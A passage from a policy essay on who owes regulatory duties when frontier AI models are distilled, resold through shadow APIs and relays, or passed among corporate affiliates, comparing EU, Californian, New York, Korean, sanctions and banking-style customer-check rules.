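Existing American law gives D some remedies against S, but they are hard to use. Huxiu's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes these remedies and their limits. Breaking into a service with thousands of false accounts may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but prosecutors can seldom reach people abroad. A model's answers are usually not trade secrets, and D would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a rival model particular abilities. The government can impose sanctions, but a company with state support may accept them and carry on.

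A House bill, H.R. 8283, would use export controls and sanctions to make unauthorised distillation more expensive for foreign companies. Huxiu's commentary reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the bill by July 2026, although the summary at the top of the page reports passage by the full House. The White House science office has also issued a memorandum that classes foreign campaigns of unauthorised distillation as a national security threat.

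As the commentary describes it, the bill protects the teacher's owner. It would punish S for taking M's answers without permission, but it would not make S test the student, add safeguards or tell users where it came from. If S had a licence, or was an American company, the bill would apparently not affect it, even though its student could be just as dangerous. Sanctions would also do little about a student whose weights S had already published.

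The commentary warns that a broad definition of distillation could catch academic research, benchmark tests and ordinary model compression. According to the commentary, the US government is also likely to ask developers for stricter checks on their customers. Those checks would burden D and, through D, companies like P that would have to prove who they are.

The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, which could affect P more directly. If D wrongly suspected P, the German company's recruitment software would receive worse answers, and P would not know why. Annex XII does not list such countermeasures among the things D must tell P, but Article 53 requires D to give P a good understanding of the model's limitations, which arguably includes knowing about them.

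### The fair-use objection

American AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the US government is inconsistent about whether companies may train models on material that others produced. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, which American copyright law allows without a licence. Eight days later US security agencies described Chinese companies' training on American models' answers as malicious.

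Copyright law may favour distillers even more than the companies whose models they copy. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright protects works by human authors, and that courts and most copyright offices do not regard a model's output as such a work. Distillation also copies a model's behaviour, and copyright does not protect ideas, systems or methods. Karim compares the distiller to a student who takes careful notes at every lecture and then builds a course from them. On this view, S would not need a fair-use defence, because it copied nothing that copyright protects.

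The reply is that the complaint was mainly about access, not copyright. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and to breaches of its terms and regional limits, and both it and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. A company may be free to learn from material and still have no right to obtain it by fraud, so the government's two positions are consistent if one concerns what a company may learn from and the other concerns how it gained access.

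That argument answers the charge of legal inconsistency better than the charge of unfairness. Many publishers also forbid automated copying in their terms, and they would say that AI companies ignored those terms. The argument also applies only to distillers who used deception, so D could not use it against someone who trains on answers that M's users have posted publicly.

This heated dispute could determine whether S can keep distilling or owes D money, but neither outcome would give anyone a duty to test the student model.

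### Should a student inherit its teacher's duties?

A legislature could require the developer of a student model to count some or all of the compute used to train its teacher. This would reflect where the student's abilities came from. But without a rule for how much teaching is enough, it would also cover a hobbyist who trains a model on a few hundred of the teacher's answers. New York's first law addressed this by requiring similar capabilities and a minimum cost. Both approaches also depend on knowing which model was the teacher, and an unauthorised distiller will not volunteer that information.

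A test of what the student can do avoids that difficulty. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it needs safeguards whether it learned from M, from another model or from textbooks. The objection is that capabilities are harder to estimate than compute, which makes testing them expensive. A regulator could reduce the cost by starting with a short set of standard tests and examining closely only those models that do well on them.

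The EU could do this without a new law. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute thresholds and add benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities. The Commission could make a high benchmark score trigger the same duty to notify that 10^25 FLOP triggers now. S would then have to report a strong student, however little compute S had used.

One obstacle would remain, because the Act compares a model with the level of the most advanced ones, which the Commission expects to rise over time. A student that matched last year's best model could therefore stay below that level, even though it could help with a weapon as much as its teacher could a year ago.

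## Who owes the duties when access to a model is resold?

Reseller R buys access to developer D's model M, or claims to, and sells that access to companies such as P, the German application company. Unlike firm F, R does not alter M, and unlike firm S, it does not train a new model on M's answers. M stays on D's computers, so D keeps its duties and most of the means to carry them out. But D no longer sees who is using M, and P cannot be sure that the answers it receives come from M.

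### Four kinds of reseller

Under the AI Act, a reseller is usually not the provider of the model it sells, even if it sells the model under its own name or trademark, because it neither developed the model nor had someone else develop it.

A cloud platform may sell M with D's permission, as Microsoft's cloud does with OpenAI's models. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that supplies its model to another company in the EU has placed it on the market and is its provider. D therefore remains the provider, and the platform has no duties under the rules for models. CERRE (2025) argues that the Act is based on a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, and that platforms hosting many models have become influential intermediaries. The platform knows its customers and can cut off a customer's access, but these rules do not require it to tell D about an accident.

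A router offers many companies' models through one API and passes each request to a supplier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) gives OpenRouter as an example of a router that discloses where it sends requests. Each model's developer remains its provider, and the router's customers can find out who that is. Article 53 requires the developer to inform any company that intends to build the model into an AI system, so a customer with that intention can claim the information even though its contract is with the router.

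R might instead sell M under its own brand. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that builds a model into a chatbot and sells it under its own name is the provider of the AI system, while the developer is still the provider of the model. If R sold only API access and called the model "R-1", R would apparently be neither kind of provider, because it built no system and did not develop or commission M. D would still owe P information about M, but P might not know that R-1 is M.

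The Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Under Article 25(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name or trademark on one that is already on the market. If P bought a finished system for scoring CVs and sold it under its own brand, P would have a provider's duties from December 2027. The rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently, so P and the maker could agree that the maker keeps them. No similar rule covers a company that puts its name on a general-purpose model. The Act also has rules for importers and distributors, but in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, both deal in AI systems, so a company that resells only access to a model is neither.

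If R runs a shadow API, which hides its source, D is M's provider as long as the requests reach M. If R substitutes another model, P would need to look for the substitute's developer instead, and the documents P obtained from D describe a model P is not using. R has probably broken D's terms and may have broken the law on misleading sales, but R would have to be found before anyone could enforce either.

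P is worse off if D has excluded the EU. P then becomes M's provider, because P builds M into a product and R builds nothing, so P must document a model that R sold in Europe against D's wishes. The exclusion must be clear and unequivocal, and D may not know how to meet that standard. The law firm Slaughter and May raises a similar question about AI systems outside the EU whose output ends up there. It says other guidance on the Act suggests that restrictions in usage terms may not be enough to show that a use was unauthorised.

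| What R does | Provider of the model (EU) | Provider of the system (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a cloud platform with D's permission | D | P |
| Routes requests and discloses its suppliers | The developer of each model | P |
| Sells API access to M as "R-1" | D | P |
| Sells a chatbot built on M under its own name | D | R |
| Puts its name on another firm's high-risk system | The developer of the model inside | R, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
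| Runs a shadow API | The developer of whichever model answers | P |

R owes no duties in any row under California's or New York's laws, because those duties depend on having trained a model and R has trained none. Selling the model under its own brand doesn't change this in either state. According to DWT, New York's financial regulator will publish a list of large developers that have filed ownership statements, but R could sell "R-1" in New York without appearing on it.

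### A foreign model on a local host

A company can sell access to an open-weight model without asking its developer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that independent measures place the model within one generation of the leading American models. A German cloud company could offer K3 from its own data centre even if Moonshot had no office in the EU.

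IONOS, a German cloud company with a catalogue of open-weight models, tells its customers that the models' developers are the providers and that the customers are deployers. This fits the guidelines, under which a developer that uploads its model to a public hub has placed it on the market. The European Commission confirms that a developer does not need a representative in the EU if its model is open source and poses no systemic risk. If the developer has no representative there, the host may be the only company within a regulator's reach, and the host does not have a provider's duties.

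If the model poses systemic risk, the Commission could fine a developer that ignored its duties or restrict the model in the EU. The Commission could not treat the host as the provider, even if the developer had excluded the EU, because the host builds no product on the model.

A host can do more than R, though, because it runs the model itself. It can test the model, add filters, watch for misuse and switch the model off. A legislature could reasonably require a host to pass on the developer's documents and report serious incidents. Requiring full safety testing would be harder to justify, because a host with hundreds of models would probably drop all but the best known.

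### What buyers of shadow APIs receive

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, carried out the first systematic audit of shadow APIs. In papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, including 21 that used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, and repeated the search with any new services they found until no more turned up. In total, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

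Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing. In most cases, a regulator trying to enforce a duty against these resellers would not know who ran the service.

Between September and December 2025, the team tested three services in depth, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and sold a wide range of models. It compared eight models at each service, or 24 endpoints (addresses advertised as serving a particular model), with the developers' official APIs. A fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its answers to selected questions, indicated that 11 endpoints (45.83%) were not serving the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from the official version.

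Two of the services sold "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China. One of them charged OpenAI's full price. Most of the 11 mismatches were less blatant. In four, the closest match was another developer's model, but in the other seven it was a model related to the advertised one, and sometimes a better one. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for, so the test may have confused some closely related models. When the team tried the test on endpoints it had built itself, the test wrongly flagged only 3% of those that served the advertised model, but that check did not include GPT-5-mini.

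The largest fall in performance was on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% of them right through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. All three shadow APIs passed the fingerprint test, though Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, cites these figures as a sign of swapped models. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. All three would have passed a check of the model's identity alone, so P would also need to test how well the model does P's own task.

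The shadow versions gave less harmful answers than the official models in some tests and more harmful answers in others. The team sent harmful requests in disguised forms and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 with one kind of disguise, while its shadow versions scored about 0.67. With another kind, one shadow version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official model scored 0.02. The second difference is tiny, but D's published test results would not be a safe guide to how a shadow version of M behaves. More expensive endpoints were no closer to the official ones in accuracy. Only four of the 24 endpoints raised no concern in any of the team's four kinds of check.

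The researchers do not extend these results to the 14 services they did not test. Their search through academic code may also have missed other parts of the market, and resellers can change suppliers at any time. A fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it, and it does not show whether the reseller meant to deceive. Passing the tests does not prove that a model is genuine either, because a good enough imitation could also pass.

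### How large is the relay market?

Many shadow APIs use relays, which are servers that pool accounts with AI developers and forward many customers' requests through those accounts. People in China call them transfer stations. Markovic (2026) reports in the news site Help Net Security that a scan by the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days, which is the source of the figure of about 10,800. The company's total later passed 80,000, an increase that may reflect a longer search as well as new relays.

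Neither number is a count of businesses, because one operator can run many relays and some relays may be private. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays used one of two free programs, so a person with some technical skill can run a private one. Qian reports that some Chinese developers do this to keep their data away from commercial operators. The relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a crackdown at any one host would achieve little.

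More than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays in the United States and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Another 17 relays sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received from it. That could fit large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling a model. Coding assistants might produce a similar pattern, since they often send long files and get short answers.

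Qian describes a market in three layers. Suppliers provide accounts, relay operators sell access through those accounts, and the customers include application companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone works in all three layers, so when a developer shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers soon find another. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such sellers advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. Chinese law requires AI services to register, but Qian says most relays ignore this requirement without consequences.

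Access through a relay can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. According to Qian, operators make money by marking up access they got cheaply and by substituting weaker models or inflating usage. Chinese developers told her that some operators also sell records of their customers' requests, but she could not verify this. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that her report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anyone can check the advertised prices, but her account of the profits is plausible but less certain. If she is right about the records and P used such a relay for its recruitment software, the applicants' CVs could be sold.

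Most of the customers are probably not AI laboratories. Lawfare lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among them. Companies that distil models can also get access by other routes. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the September advisory from American security agencies names transfer stations as well as cloud providers and aggregators that obscure user data. A rule covering only shadow APIs would therefore miss some of the traffic it was meant to stop.

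### How banks treat their customers' customers

A bank has to identify each customer, find out who owns a corporate customer, and watch the account for unusual activity. These checks work less well when the customer is another bank. For example, a Kenyan bank with no branch in New York can hold an account with an American bank, called a correspondent account, and use it to pay dollars on behalf of its own customers. The American bank knows the Kenyan bank but has never checked the people whose money passes through the account. The Kenyan bank may also let a third bank use the account, and the American bank knows even less about that bank's customers. Similarly, D knows R but has not checked the people who use the model through R's account.

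Recommendation 13 of FATF's international standards covers these accounts. The bank providing the account must learn about the other bank's business and reputation, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from its own senior managers. If the other bank's customers can use the account directly, the provider must be satisfied that the other bank has checked them and can supply the information on request. The provider must also refuse to deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence in their home country and are not part of a supervised financial group.

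Banks still have to notice when a customer is sharing its account. PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) covers American examiners' advice on how to tell whether a foreign bank is giving other institutions access to its account. A payment normally carries the names of its sender and recipient, which the bank can examine, but a request to M through R's account need not carry any information about P.

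Under Recommendation 17, a bank can rely on another institution's checks only if that institution is regulated and supervised. The bank must get the necessary information immediately and be able to obtain copies of the documents, and it remains ultimately responsible for the checks. American rules on identifying customers are more lenient. A bank that reasonably relies on another regulated institution, under a contract with yearly certifications, is not responsible for that institution's mistakes.

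Regulators have not settled how these rules apply to longer chains. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes the same problem for stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. A token can pass through several wallets and intermediaries before anyone exchanges it for dollars, and American regulators are working out how to apply customer identification rules along the way.

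### The banking rules applied to AI

If AI companies had to check customers as banks do, D would establish who R is and who owns it, and R would do the same for P. Some developers already do part of this voluntarily. Qian reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such a check identifies only the account holder, not the people whose requests the account holder forwards.

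The rules on correspondent accounts deal with that problem more directly. D would have to ask whether R resells access, what kind of customers it has, and whether they resell it too. D would refuse a reseller with no real presence anywhere, as banks refuse shell banks, and R would have to identify a customer when D had a good reason to ask. D could then warn P about a fault in M through R, and P could report an accident to D the same way. R could also attach a customer number to each request. D could then see that the same customer had sent a series of suspicious requests, without knowing it was P, and ask R who it was.

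A reliance rule would let D leave the checks to R but hold D responsible if R did them badly. This would give D a strong reason to choose its resellers carefully and inspect their work. But the banking rule works because supervisors watch both parties, and nobody supervises AI resellers like this. If a legislature copied the rule exactly, D could rely on no one. It would have to license resellers first, or allow reliance only on a few large cloud platforms. The second option would strengthen companies that are already dominant. The rule would also be hard to apply to a relay that used accounts in other people's names, because D would not know it was relying on anyone.

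Cobbe and colleagues suggested customer checks for AI services in 2023. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) goes further and proposes "Know Your Vendor" and ownership disclosure for all resellers and business customers in the chain. It draws on the spyware trade, where sellers set up new companies abroad when one country tightens its rules. The proposal is meant to keep American models away from hostile states, but the same records would help a regulator find R. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that Washington already has the tools to act against illegal resellers. Even if Washington succeeded, legal resellers would still have no duty to tell P which model it was buying.

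### Privacy, cost and displacement

People ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble and politics, so a company that has both their names and their questions has more information about them than a bank has about most customers. A hacker could steal those records and a government could demand them. Qian adds that identity checks create demand for other people's identities, and that criminals can reuse a face or document to open bank accounts in the victim's name. Customer numbers would reduce the risk from stolen or demanded records, since D would hold the requests and R the names. Limiting full checks to businesses and very heavy users would reduce both risks. Shadow APIs give their users little privacy in any case, because the operator can read everything that passes through.

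The cost would fall hardest on small resellers, which would need staff and systems for the checks. They might lose more if D stopped supplying them. Banks that became liable for their customers' customers have often closed accounts for whole countries or industries instead of examining each account. D could similarly keep a few large platforms and drop small routers, leaving P with fewer suppliers and probably higher prices.

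Further evidence supports the objection that checks drive buyers to sellers who do none. According to ASIS International, a House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American laboratories had tightened their controls. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the relays the natural result of the bans. The relays sell access for less than the official price, although controls are supposed to make forbidden access at least more expensive. The experiments with shell companies also support the objection, since a customer who approached about a dozen providers could expect one to ask for no documents.

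This objection is strong against using checks to keep determined people out, but weaker against using them to assign duties, because P is not hiding and wants to know what it is buying. If authorised resellers had to name their sources and pass on warnings and incident reports, P could choose one of them. A regulator could then require makers of high-risk products to buy only through documented channels. R might remain out of the regulator's reach, but P has an address in Germany and would break the rule by buying from R.

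Developers could also reduce the demand for relays. Zhang and colleagues recommend academic discounts, sponsored access for researchers, and an official way to check whether an endpoint is genuine. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that companies that want to resell American models should reach agreements with the developers. Cheaper legal access would probably draw many students and hobbyists away from relays where D is willing to sell. It would not help in countries that D excludes for security reasons, where most known relay customers are.

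## Can subsidiaries and offshore affiliates put a developer beyond the rules?

A developer can also pass its model to a company with the same owners. Suppose the owners set up one company in California to train a model, a second to fine-tune it, and a third to sell access from a country with no AI law. The owners keep all the profits, but each company can say that a duty belongs to one of the others. Most groups have ordinary reasons for this kind of structure, such as tax or local employment rules, so a law cannot assume that every affiliate was set up to evade it.

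Williams and colleagues describe how a developer barred by law from training on certain data could get around the ban by setting up a separate subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. In a footnote, they suggest holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the development or deployment, instead of the company that directly acts. They do not define economic authority, but a regulator could ask who pays for the computing, who approves a release and who receives the revenue. The laws now in force use other tests.

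### Affiliates in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The definition sets no minimum ownership percentage, so it can cover someone who runs a company while owning only 30% of its shares. Neither law defines control, so courts would have to decide the doubtful cases.

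The $500 million revenue test in *California SB 53* (2025) includes affiliates' revenue. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes New York's test as identical. D therefore cannot get below the threshold by recording its sales in A's accounts. If D earned nothing and A earned $600 million, D would still have to publish a frontier AI framework.

Neither law adds up the affiliates' computing, because each law's test is based on what a person has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and its sister company continues the training with 2×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 FLOP is over the 10^26 threshold, so the result is arguably a frontier model, but on the more natural reading neither company is a frontier developer. In the same way, four companies in a group could each use 7.5×10^25 FLOP and together match the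 3×10^26 behind D's model M.

The New York State Legislature defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the attorney general could argue that sister companies are one person and that their computing should be added together. SB 53's own definitions have no such wording. California could argue instead that the parent company "initiated the training", which both laws treat like training a model. But to be covered, the parent must also have used computing or intended to, and it could reply that only its subsidiaries did.

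Another gap concerns the transparency report that a frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to "a third party", but neither law specifies whether an affiliate is one. If A is a third party, D deploys M when it hands it to A, and must publish the report. If A is not, D can claim that it has deployed nothing, and A, which sells the model, has no duty to publish because it is not a frontier developer. A court might treat A's sales as D's own, but an explicit rule would be clearer.

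Counting the parent's revenue also does not impose any duties on the parent. The company that trained the model must publish the framework, report incidents and pay any penalties. If that company has few assets, the state may struggle to collect, because company law normally protects shareholders from a subsidiary's debts. New York's rule on ownership statements goes further, letting the state's financial regulator fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model there without a current statement. That could include A, but the fine is only $1,000 a day.

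A developer can escape the revenue test without using subsidiaries. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has few sales is not a large developer, because an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up or shares a controlling owner with it. The start-up would still have to report incidents, but New York could not fine it for failing to, because the state reserves civil enforcement for large developers, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

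Moving the training abroad would help D less than splitting it. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would cover M if A sold M there. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California.

### The EU's market test

D could not escape the EU's AI Act just by having A run M abroad, because the provider's location does not matter under the Act. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market once it is available in the EU through an API, a download, a cloud service or a finished product. It also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

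Affiliates can change who the provider is, though. If A commissioned M from D and sold it in Europe under its own name, A would be the provider and have the provider's duties. The owners of both companies could arrange this by contract and make whichever company had the least to lose the provider. The guidelines do not discuss common ownership, but they call for a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore disregard a contract that did not reflect who had actually decided to build M.

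The group would gain less from putting its fine-tuning in a separate company. If a sister company fine-tunes M on D's instructions, it is acting on D's behalf, so D remains responsible for the new version. Responsibility then depends on who gave the instructions, which is close to the test of economic authority that Williams and colleagues suggest.

### Can an exclusion clause shift the duty to P?

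An exclusion clause can shift the duty to P, the German application company. If D has clearly excluded a market and P builds M into a product for that market, P becomes M's provider. But D has to give up the European market to shift the duty this way.

The clause works only if M is not already on the EU market. Once D has supplied M to even one customer there, M is on the market and D is its provider, so D cannot exclude only P while keeping its other European customers.

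The case is harder if D's contract with A forbids sales to Europe and A sells to P anyway. D could cite the contract and argue that P is now the provider. But the exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal" and must cover distribution as well as use. P could reply that D has not excluded Europe if D's sister company is selling M there and the same owners are collecting the money. P's argument is strong, but the guidelines do not address it, and P would bear the risk until the Commission or a court accepted it.

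| How M reaches P | Provider of M |
|---|---|
| D sells access to P | D |
| D supplies A outside the EU without excluding Europe, and A sells to P | Most likely D |
| A commissions M from D and sells it under A's own name | A |
| D excludes Europe, A complies, and P obtains M some other way | P |
| D excludes Europe, but A sells to P anyway | Open to dispute: D or P |

M poses systemic risk, so P would have the safety duties of Article 55. P could not carry them out in any case, because it would have no access to M's weights. In practice, P would have to stop using M or break the law.

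The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to meet the Act's requirements. The rule gives companies like P a reason to ask where a model comes from and whether its developer allows its use in Europe. P can protect itself by demanding written confirmation from D before signing a contract with A. But a small company that has never heard of the rule would be badly exposed.

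### Representatives and domestic agents

A regulator also needs someone to contact. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. According to the guide *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative must check that the provider has prepared its documentation and met its obligations, keep copies of the documentation for ten years, and help the authorities with their inquiries.

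A representative can therefore supply documents, but it cannot repair M or switch it off. If the representative has reason to believe that D is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office but leaves it without a local contact when it most needs one. A developer that intends to ignore the Act may never appoint a representative.

South Korea has a similar rule in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. An AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic agent if it has at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or a million daily users in South Korea. If the agent breaks the rules while acting for the company, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won,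 or about $20,000, which is too small to deter a company of that size. The thresholds also exclude small foreign developers, even those with dangerous models.

### Developers with no local office

Privacy regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than AI regulators have. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not withdrawn it at her request. Apple and Google, which have offices in Europe, then had to decide whether to remove the app.

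DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator. It appointed a local agent in February 2025 and suspended new downloads of its app, then resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, has been harder to deal with. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unlawful. The authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

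These were privacy cases, but AI regulators would be in much the same position. A foreign developer has a reason to cooperate if it has something to lose in the country, such as a place in the app stores, but Clearview had little to lose in the Netherlands. If A sells access to M from abroad and has no assets in Europe, a German authority can put more pressure on P than on A.

### The 50 per cent rules

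Sanctions law deals with subsidiaries more simply. The US Treasury lists people and companies that Americans may not do business with. Under its 50 per cent rule, the restrictions also apply to any company in which listed parties together own at least half, even if that company is not itself listed. A listed company therefore cannot escape the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary each time the government lists an old one.

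The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, adopted a similar rule, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) says BIS modelled it on the Treasury's. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule took effect immediately and extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies on the restricted party lists.

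The White House suspended the rule after six weeks, from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China, although the suspension covers every country. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, a guide from a company that sells data on sanctions risks, reports that the Treasury Secretary had signalled the extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with China. While the rule is suspended, a listed company's subsidiary can usually buy what its parent cannot, unless it is acting as the parent's agent or front.

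According to Kharon, BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners and repeats the calculation at each level of ownership. Suppose two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, which owns 50% of a fourth. Because listed companies own half of the third company, the rule treats it as restricted. Its 50% stake then makes the fourth company restricted too, even though multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies only 25% of the fourth.

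Starting again at each level also makes the rule easy to avoid. Suppose a listed company, L, owns 49% of company X, and a friendly investor owns the other 51%. L also owns 40% of company Y directly, and X owns the remaining 60%. L's total interest in Y's profits is 40% + (49% × 60%) = 69.4%. But L owns less than half of X, so X is not restricted. The rule therefore counts only L's direct 40% of Y, and Y is not restricted either. If L bought one more percentage point of X, X would become restricted, and the rule would count 100% of Y as belonging to restricted owners.

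Control alone does not bring a company under the rule, so Y would be outside it even if L had the right to appoint Y's whole board. BIS tries to make up for this by treating a large minority stake or shared managers as a warning sign. An exporter that sees one must investigate further, and an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds. If it cannot find out, it needs a licence before it can sell.

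That last requirement would be useful in AI law. D would have to find out who owned a reseller or get official permission to supply it, so a reseller could no longer gain by hiding its owner. The 50 per cent test itself would be less useful because it runs only from a listed company down to its subsidiaries. D and A are sister companies and neither owns the other, so a rule that started from D would miss A. SB 53's definition of an affiliate covers both because the same owners control them.

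### Looking to the parent's headquarters

In November 2026 BIS introduced a different test for access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

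This test covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary without requiring anyone to add up ownership percentages. But a group could escape it by moving its headquarters, and the ultimate parent may be unclear when no shareholder has a majority.

The rule also adds up computing across "linked data centers" (sites connected so that they work as one), so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the work between buildings. California and New York have no similar rule for sister companies that divide the training of a model.

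The new rule covers chips but not models. It also abolished the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the next administration had decided not to enforce. American export controls therefore no longer have a category specifically for weights like M's.

### Sales bans based on ownership

Some developers apply their own ownership tests. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from countries where it does not sell, such as China, were using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore banned any company whose ownership puts it under such a country's control, wherever the company operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

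Anthropic's threshold is ownership of more than 50%, slightly higher than the BIS threshold of 50%. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Singaporean company would meet the BIS threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic could still refuse to serve it, because its ban isn't limited to majority-owned companies.

Anthropic argues that China can legally compel companies under its control, wherever they operate, to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that such companies could distil Anthropic's models. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore exist to get around controls and acquire American technology.

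Other developers do supply offshore units of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google both confirmed that they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). OpenAI also does not offer its products in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Bringing back the Affiliates Rule might not stop these sales, because it would apply only if the parent were on one of the lists the rule uses and if API access to a model counted as an export.

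The table compares how the tests would treat a sister company and a company that somebody controls with a 49% stake.

| Test | Who uses it | Covers a sister company? | Covers control with 49%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | California and New York, for revenue only | Yes | Yes, if the state can prove control |
| Ownership of 50% or more | US Treasury; BIS, but suspended until 10 January 2027 | Only if listed parties own half of it | No, though BIS expects closer checks |
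| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | BIS, for remote access to chips | Yes, if the shared parent is in a restricted country | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent |
| Control from an unsupported region | Anthropic | Yes, if the shared owner is based there | Yes, if the stake gives control |

A private ban is quick to introduce, and a trade deal between governments cannot suspend it. But it works best against customers who are honest about their owners. Five months after announcing the ban, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of getting access through fraudulent accounts.

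There is also a case for selling openly to the Singapore units, because the developer then knows who the customer is and can watch for misuse or warn it about a fault. A banned company may instead turn to a relay that hides its identity. Anthropic would reply that monitoring cannot stop a government from compelling the customer to hand over what it has learned. The strength of that reply depends on what the model can do. Either way, the ban determines who may use a model but doesn't require anyone to test it or inform its users.

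### Regulating companies instead of models

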